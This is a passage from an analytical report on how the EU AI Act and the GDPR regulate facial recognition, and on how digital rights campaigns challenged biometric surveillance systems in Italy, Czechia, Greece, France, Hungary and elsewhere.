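The later passage is right, and one of the Act's recitals explains why. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help interpret a law but create no rules of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 39* page states that the GDPR already prohibits biometric processing for purposes other than law enforcement, "subject to limited exceptions". Data protection authorities have used that prohibition to stop some remote identification systems. EDRi infers that the exceptions can never justify remote identification,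 but the recital does not state this.

The AI Act adds high-risk duties for these private systems from December 2027. Soares quotes Laura Caroli, a former co-negotiator of the Act, who warned that a system sold before then could remain outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially altered it. The 2030 deadline applies only to public authorities, so it would not cover a supermarket's system.

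Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If police also use such a system to look for burglars, the Act should apply. According to Pingen (2025), the Commission's guidelines call for reading the exclusions narrowly. EDRi and one of its members, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, argue that a blanket exclusion conflicts with the EU treaties, and EDRi's guide suggests challenging it in court. Outsiders will find it hard to check what a security service uses its cameras for, so the limits of even a narrow exclusion would be hard to enforce.

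The ban leaves out border control areas and, according to EDRi, migration detention centres, because the Act does not count them as "publicly accessible space". Extending the ban to border control areas would not have affected ordinary passport gates, because comparing a traveller with their own passport photo is verification, but it would have affected cameras that compare everyone in the area with a watchlist.

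#ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of digital rights and migrants' rights groups that includes EDRi, led the opposition to this exclusion. In a joint statement of March 2024, *A dangerous precedent*, it argued that the Act had created a separate, weaker set of rules for police, migration and security authorities. The transitional dates support that complaint, since the EU's existing databases for visas, asylum and border crossings have until the end of 2030 to comply.

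### One suspect in a railway station

Suppose police are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery and expect him to pass through a railway station on Friday. Armed robbery is on the Act's list of offences, and in their country it carries up to ten years in prison.

Police looking for a suspect at a station cannot use live facial recognition if the country has no law authorising it, even if a judge would approve. If the country has a law that covers the suspect's offence, police can ask a court to approve a search for him at that station during the hours when they expect him. The cameras will still scan every passenger, and police cannot arrest him based on the computer's match alone. No national law can authorise a live search for someone suspected of shoplifting.

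On Saturday, police can search Friday's recordings without an authorising law of that kind, and they could do so for shoplifting too. Once Article 26(10) applies to their system, they will have to request approval within 48 hours because they already have a suspect. They would not need approval if they had only a picture of an unknown robber and wanted to identify them.

The company that owns the station might look for the man itself. Article 5 would not stop it, but the GDPR probably would. The company could not rely on passengers' consent, so it would need another exception, such as a law that recognises a substantial public interest. If it ran the search on behalf of the police, the rules for law enforcement would apply instead.

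At a border post, police could run a live biometric search for a person without the authorising law or court approval that Article 5 otherwise requires. Data protection law would still apply, as would the Act's duties for high-risk systems once they take effect.

### The demands and the final law

The table compares the petition's demands, as its annex and organisers set them out, with the amended Act.

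| Demand | What lawmakers adopted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live identification by police | A ban, unless a national law allows one or more of three purposes | A ban without exceptions |
| Ban live identification by companies and other public bodies | High-risk duties from December 2027, alongside the GDPR | A ban in the Act itself |
| Ban retrospective identification | Authorisation for some police searches and a ban on untargeted ones, from December 2027 or later | A general ban, or at least a limit to serious crimes |
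| Ban the sorting of people by biometric traits | A ban on inferring race, beliefs, union membership or sexuality | Gender, health and disability; some police uses |
| Ban emotion recognition | A ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Policing, borders, shops and streets |
| Cover all publicly accessible spaces | Streets, stations, shops and similar places, for live identification by police | Border control areas; any place where the purpose is solely national security |
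| Cover online spaces | A ban on untargeted scraping of face images | Targeted scraping; voices and other biometrics |
| Stop development and testing | A ban on selling some systems in the EU | Research, laboratory testing and exports; the sale of live identification systems |

### Enforcement so far

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. About 40 of their 135 pages deal with live identification by police. They confirm that police need a national law before using any of the exceptions, and they leave deployments to be assessed case by case. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

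A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the ban on live identification is aimed at police, and each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. It described responsibility as scattered among many national bodies. The timetable was probably another reason, because the rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, but the chapter with the main enforcement powers and the right to complain to a market surveillance authority did not apply until 2 August 2026. Until then, people who wanted to challenge a camera system had to rely mainly on data protection authorities and the courts.

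## National campaigns: complaints, moratoria and new police laws

The groups behind Reclaim Your Face were using data protection law against camera systems before the AI Act existed. Their complaints led to large fines, and some systems were shut down. But regulators struggle to collect fines from companies on other continents, and a government can pass a law to permit a police system that a regulator stopped for lacking a legal basis.

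### How a complaint works

Under the GDPR, anyone who believes an organisation is misusing their data can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, usually in the country where they live. They can also ask a non-profit to act for them. The authority can demand documents and inspect premises. If it finds a breach, it can order the organisation to erase data or stop processing it, and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Either side can challenge the outcome in court.

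Police systems fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, which leaves fines to national law. An order to stop using a system usually matters more than a fine, because a fine only moves money between public budgets. The directive also requires police to consult the data protection authority before they start especially risky processing, so the authority can object to a system that nobody has complained about.

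### Five complaints against Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells searches of its database of scraped face photos, mainly to police. In May 2021 Privacy International, the Italian Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb, an Austrian privacy litigation group, filed coordinated complaints against the company in five countries. Clearview has no office in the EU, so no single authority could take the lead and each regulator decided for itself.

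| Country | Complaint by | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Hermes Center | March 2022: erase data on people in Italy and stop collecting it | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | Privacy International | May 2022: erase data on UK residents and stop collecting it | £7.5 million |
| Greece | Homo Digitalis | July 2022: erase data on people in Greece and stop collecting it | €20 million |
| France | Privacy International | October 2022: erase data on people in France and stop collecting it | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
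| Austria | noyb | May 2023: erase the complainant's data | None |

The partners' role varied by country. In Greece, Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of one of its members, Marina Zacharopoulou, and Reclaim Your Face describes the fine as the regulator's response to that complaint. In Italy, the journalist Riccardo Coluccini and other individuals complained alongside the organisations. The British and French regulators had already opened investigations in 2020, so the partners there added evidence and pressure to existing cases.

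Getting Clearview to comply was much harder. The company argued that EU law did not apply to it, and it had no European office or bank account that a regulator could easily reach. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the European decisions and that regulators had found no way to enforce them. By then the Dutch authority had fined Clearview €30.5 million in a separate case, bringing its EU fines to almost €96 million. A criminal case could put more pressure on the managers, who would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe.

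Clearview did contest the British fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023 because it considered the company's work for foreign police forces outside the regulator's jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator had jurisdiction and sent the case back, but the regulator had still not collected any money.

The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping has since made the legal case against Clearview clearer, but even a larger fine would be no easier to collect, because the company has no assets in Europe to seize.

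### Italy rejects live scanning and suspends new systems

Italian police have used face-matching software called SARI since 2018. One version, SARI Enterprise, compares a photo of an unknown person with police records. The Interior Ministry also bought SARI Real Time, which would have checked the faces of passers-by against a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. The ministry asked Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to review SARI Real Time. The Garante rejected it in April 2021, finding that no law permitted the processing and warning that the system would move police from watching particular people to watching everyone.

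Reclaim Your Face lists the Garante's decision among its national successes. Italian partners had campaigned against facial recognition, but they at most contributed to the decision, since the Garante was reviewing the ministry's own plan. SARI Enterprise stayed in use.

The campaign's account also says that the Garante adopted a moratorium that month, but it was Parliament that adopted it, in December 2021. Parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in places open to the public until the end of 2023, then extended the suspension to the end of 2025. In early 2026 it extended the suspension again, to 31 December 2027, on a proposal by Riccardo Magi of the small liberal party +Europa.

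The moratorium is strictest for private operators. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian rights groups that includes Hermes Center and Privacy Network, explains that the owner of a cinema or supermarket may not install such a system. Police may do so if the Garante gives a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors don't need one for their own investigations. The coalition calls its work "fundamental" to the extension. This self-assessment is one of the more credible claims of influence by campaign partners, because the coalition had lobbied for the measure and got it. It still wants a complete ban.

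### The cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium

One of Italy's largest stadiums had facial recognition for most of the moratorium's first four years. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) reconstructs what happened from inspection reports and unpublished emails.

The Garante had approved a facial recognition project there in 2016, under older law. In 2021 the stadium's state-owned operator installed a different system, run under the Interior Ministry. When it was active, cameras took seven photos of each person entering. The system kept the photos for seven days with the ticket details, including name, date of birth and seat. After a crime, an operator could upload a suspect's picture and search all the spectators for the closest matches.

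It is not clear when the system turned the photos into templates. If it did so at the gate, it was building a biometric database of everyone at the match, rather than storing ordinary photos and creating templates only after a crime. Rijtano's anonymous source said the 2021 system may have created templates in advance, unlike the 2016 one.

The Garante first inspected the new system in August 2024, three years after it was installed. In March 2025 Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi told the Senate that it complied with privacy rules. On 28 May, in an email marked "extremely urgent", the Garante told his ministry that the system still had no adequate legal basis and asked it to suspend the system. The ministry did so the next day. The Garante's investigation into possible sanctions was still open in September 2026.

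The campaign's partners deserve little credit for this, because they commented on the case after Rijtano's outlet, IrpiMedia, had uncovered the documents. IrpiMedia first reported on the system in 2023, a year before the first inspection, but this does not prove that its reporting prompted the Garante to act.

The email relied on data protection law, although the AI Act's ban on live identification had applied for almost four months. The system searched stored photos, so arguing that it lacked a legal basis was simpler than invoking the ban, but the government could answer that argument by passing a new law.

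### The police decree of 2026

Italy needed a national law before its police could use the Act's exceptions for live identification. The government's draft decree, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, reached the Chamber of Deputies on 24 June 2026. Most of the dispute concerned Articles 8 and 10.

Article 8 allowed live identification to prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats, and to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that under the draft, a police chief would ask a public prosecutor for permission, which would last up to 15 days and could be extended. In criminal proceedings, a judge would decide instead.

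Critics objected to the prosecutor's role. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) points out that other parts of Italian criminal procedure leave this kind of authorisation to a judge, because the prosecutor represents one side. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so they may count as the "judicial authority" that the AI Act requires. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Estonian case that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone data. Opponents could use that judgment to challenge Article 8.

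Article 10 covered retrospective identification, and its draft went further than the stadium system was known to have gone. Cameras could make a template of the face of everyone who entered a match, concert, demonstration or other event with public order concerns, and police could keep the templates for seven days. If somebody then committed a crime, police could search the templates for a person already under suspicion. An officer chosen by the local police chief would be responsible for these searches.

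On 14 July the Garante objected that collecting everyone's biometric data in advance did not comply with the AI Act. It also thought the draft defined the places too broadly, according to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026). The government still tried to speed up the decree on 29 July. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office, and Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, announced an urgent question to the Commission.

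The next day, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Act prohibited facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, but that the Commission did not have all the facts needed to judge the Italian case in advance. Italian media treated this as a rebuke, and Il Sole 24 Ore called it a "veto", although the ban concerned live identification and the most disputed part of the decree was about searching stored data. The statement still mattered politically. The same day, a committee of the Chamber postponed its vote after an objection from Forza Italia, one of the governing parties.

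The government approved an amended decree on 4 August. Cameras could still photograph everyone who entered and store the pictures for seven days, but software could turn them into templates only after a crime. For live searches, police would have to build a separate comparison database for each authorised use and delete it when the authorisation expired. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) adds that the new version gave the Garante a stronger role and ruled out a permanent biometric archive.

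The change to Article 10 closely followed the Garante's objection, so the regulator probably deserves the most credit for it. Forza Italia's objection gave the government a reason to compromise. The campaign's partners had argued for much more, and the resulting decree was the kind of law they had wanted to prevent.

The amendment also made less practical difference than the argument over templates might suggest. Police no longer hold a biometric database of innocent spectators, which reduces the harm from a leak and makes casual searches harder. But they can still hold a photo of everyone who attends a match, linked to a name and a seat, and use software to produce templates from the photos when they investigate a crime.

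### What has changed since the decree took effect

The decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. The government published it in the Official Gazette on 15 September, and it took effect on 30 September, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported.

The published text lets police use live identification with judicial authorisation. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, they may also use it to look for people suspected of certain offences on the EU's list and, in some cases, for fugitives. Police may link photos from sensitive venues to ticket data, but may search them only after a crime, and the photos are automatically deleted after seven days. This gives a legal basis to something very close to what the Garante had stopped at the Olympic Stadium 16 months earlier.

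*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported the change the day after the decree took effect. The decree made live searches lawful but did not itself turn on any cameras, and it remains unclear which systems police have used since. The stadium's system was still off on 9 September. Outsiders may struggle to find out when it is switched back on, because the Interior Ministry has refused to disclose the system's technical specifications or how often it identified anyone. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali says the authorities have repeatedly cited state secrecy in response to its requests for information on police use of the technology.

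It is also unclear how the decree affects the moratorium. Parliament suspended these systems until Italy adopted comprehensive legislation on them, or until the end of 2027 at the latest. The government could argue that the decree is that legislation for the police. Cinemas and supermarkets have a weaker argument, since this part of the decree regulates only police work.

More Italian stadiums are likely to install facial recognition. Italy will co-host the 2032 European football championship, and L'Indipendente's *Sorvegliare e punire* (2026) describes Interior Ministry guidelines that would require the technology at every candidate stadium. Under the decree, private organisers install and maintain the equipment, while the ministry is responsible for the data.

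### Complaints in Prague, Karlsruhe and Athens

Police at Prague airport had used live facial recognition since 2018 to look for people on a watchlist. IuRe, EDRi's Czech member and the campaign's leading group in the country, complained to the data protection authority and kept the system in the news. When the AI Act's ban took effect in February 2025, Czechia had no national law authorising live identification, but the police kept the system running until August.

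The campaign's two main instruments worked together in this case, as IuRe had put the system under scrutiny and the ban left the police without a plausible defence. It is the clearest case of the Act helping to stop a system already in use, although nobody had imposed a penalty under it. The shutdown could be temporary, because the Czech parliament could still pass a law authorising the system.

Authorities in the German city of Karlsruhe planned to install cameras that would analyse passers-by and flag conspicuous behaviour. They dropped the project in May 2021 after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club complained. Reclaim Your Face attributes the decision to the complaint. Projects are easier to stop at the planning stage, before the city has paid for the equipment and the police rely on it.

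The Greek police signed a contract in 2019 for portable devices that would let officers check people's faces and fingerprints during street stops. Homo Digitalis took this "smart policing" programme to the Greek data protection authority in March 2020, prompting it to open an investigation that August. The investigation did not by itself suspend the programme.

Greece's data protection authority fined the Greek Migration Ministry €175,000 in April 2024 over two surveillance systems in asylum camps, following a complaint by Homo Digitalis and others. One system analysed camera footage and the other used fingerprints to control who came in and out.

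The campaign's list of successes includes a €200,000 fine against Bocconi University in Milan for using software that monitored students during online exams. The fine does not belong on the list because, although the software processed biometric data unlawfully, it did not monitor a public space, and the campaign does not describe any part its partners played in the case.

### New laws in Serbia, Portugal, France and Hungary

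Some partners tried to stop laws that would authorise biometric surveillance. In Belgrade, the Interior Ministry had bought cameras capable of facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, opposed them for two and a half years through its campaign Thousands of Cameras. In September 2021 the government withdrew a draft law that would have legalised mass biometric surveillance, and in December 2022 it withdrew a second version.

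Reclaim Your Face credits both SHARE and international pressure for the first withdrawal. That seems fair, because SHARE had turned an obscure purchase into a national issue. But the cameras were still in place, and Serbia is not in the EU, so the AI Act would not stop the government from trying again.

The Portuguese government also withdrew a proposal on video surveillance and facial recognition. The Portuguese group D3 had led the opposition, and EDRi and other campaign members had written to the main parties in support. They contributed to the withdrawal, although the campaign offers no evidence of the government's reasons.

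France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed police to test software that detects events such as abandoned bags, dense crowds and people moving against the flow. The law excluded facial recognition, so the software was meant to work without identifying anyone. La Quadrature du Net, EDRi's member in Paris, objected that the software would still get the public used to automated surveillance, and that the same cameras could later run other software.

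The group failed to stop the law. The trial ended in March 2025, after an official evaluation had found that the software performed unevenly. The government had tried to extend it, but France's Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds, because it had no proper connection with the bill that contained it. The campaigners had little to do with that decision. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed to revive the trial until the end of 2027. The campaigners' prediction that the temporary measure would outlast the event it was introduced for seems to have been right.

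Hungary's law of March 2025 came closest to what the campaign had warned about. It let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Those people could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). EDRi and other groups argued that this violated the AI Act, because attending a banned march is far less serious than the offences that can justify live identification.

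Their argument depended partly on how quickly the police would identify people. Officers could film the march and send still images to a state institute, which would compare them with official photos. The ban on live identification could apply if the institute worked quickly enough, but the Act did not yet restrict a search that took days. Data protection law still applied, but somebody would have had to enforce it against a government that had written the surveillance into law.

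More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest on 28 June 2025, despite the ban. Police announced in July that they would not take action against attendees. The campaign's partners had publicised the law and supplied legal arguments against it, but the size of the crowd probably did more than their work to make mass fines impractical. The march went ahead without the technology being switched off, and the law still gave police a way to identify people at a smaller march.
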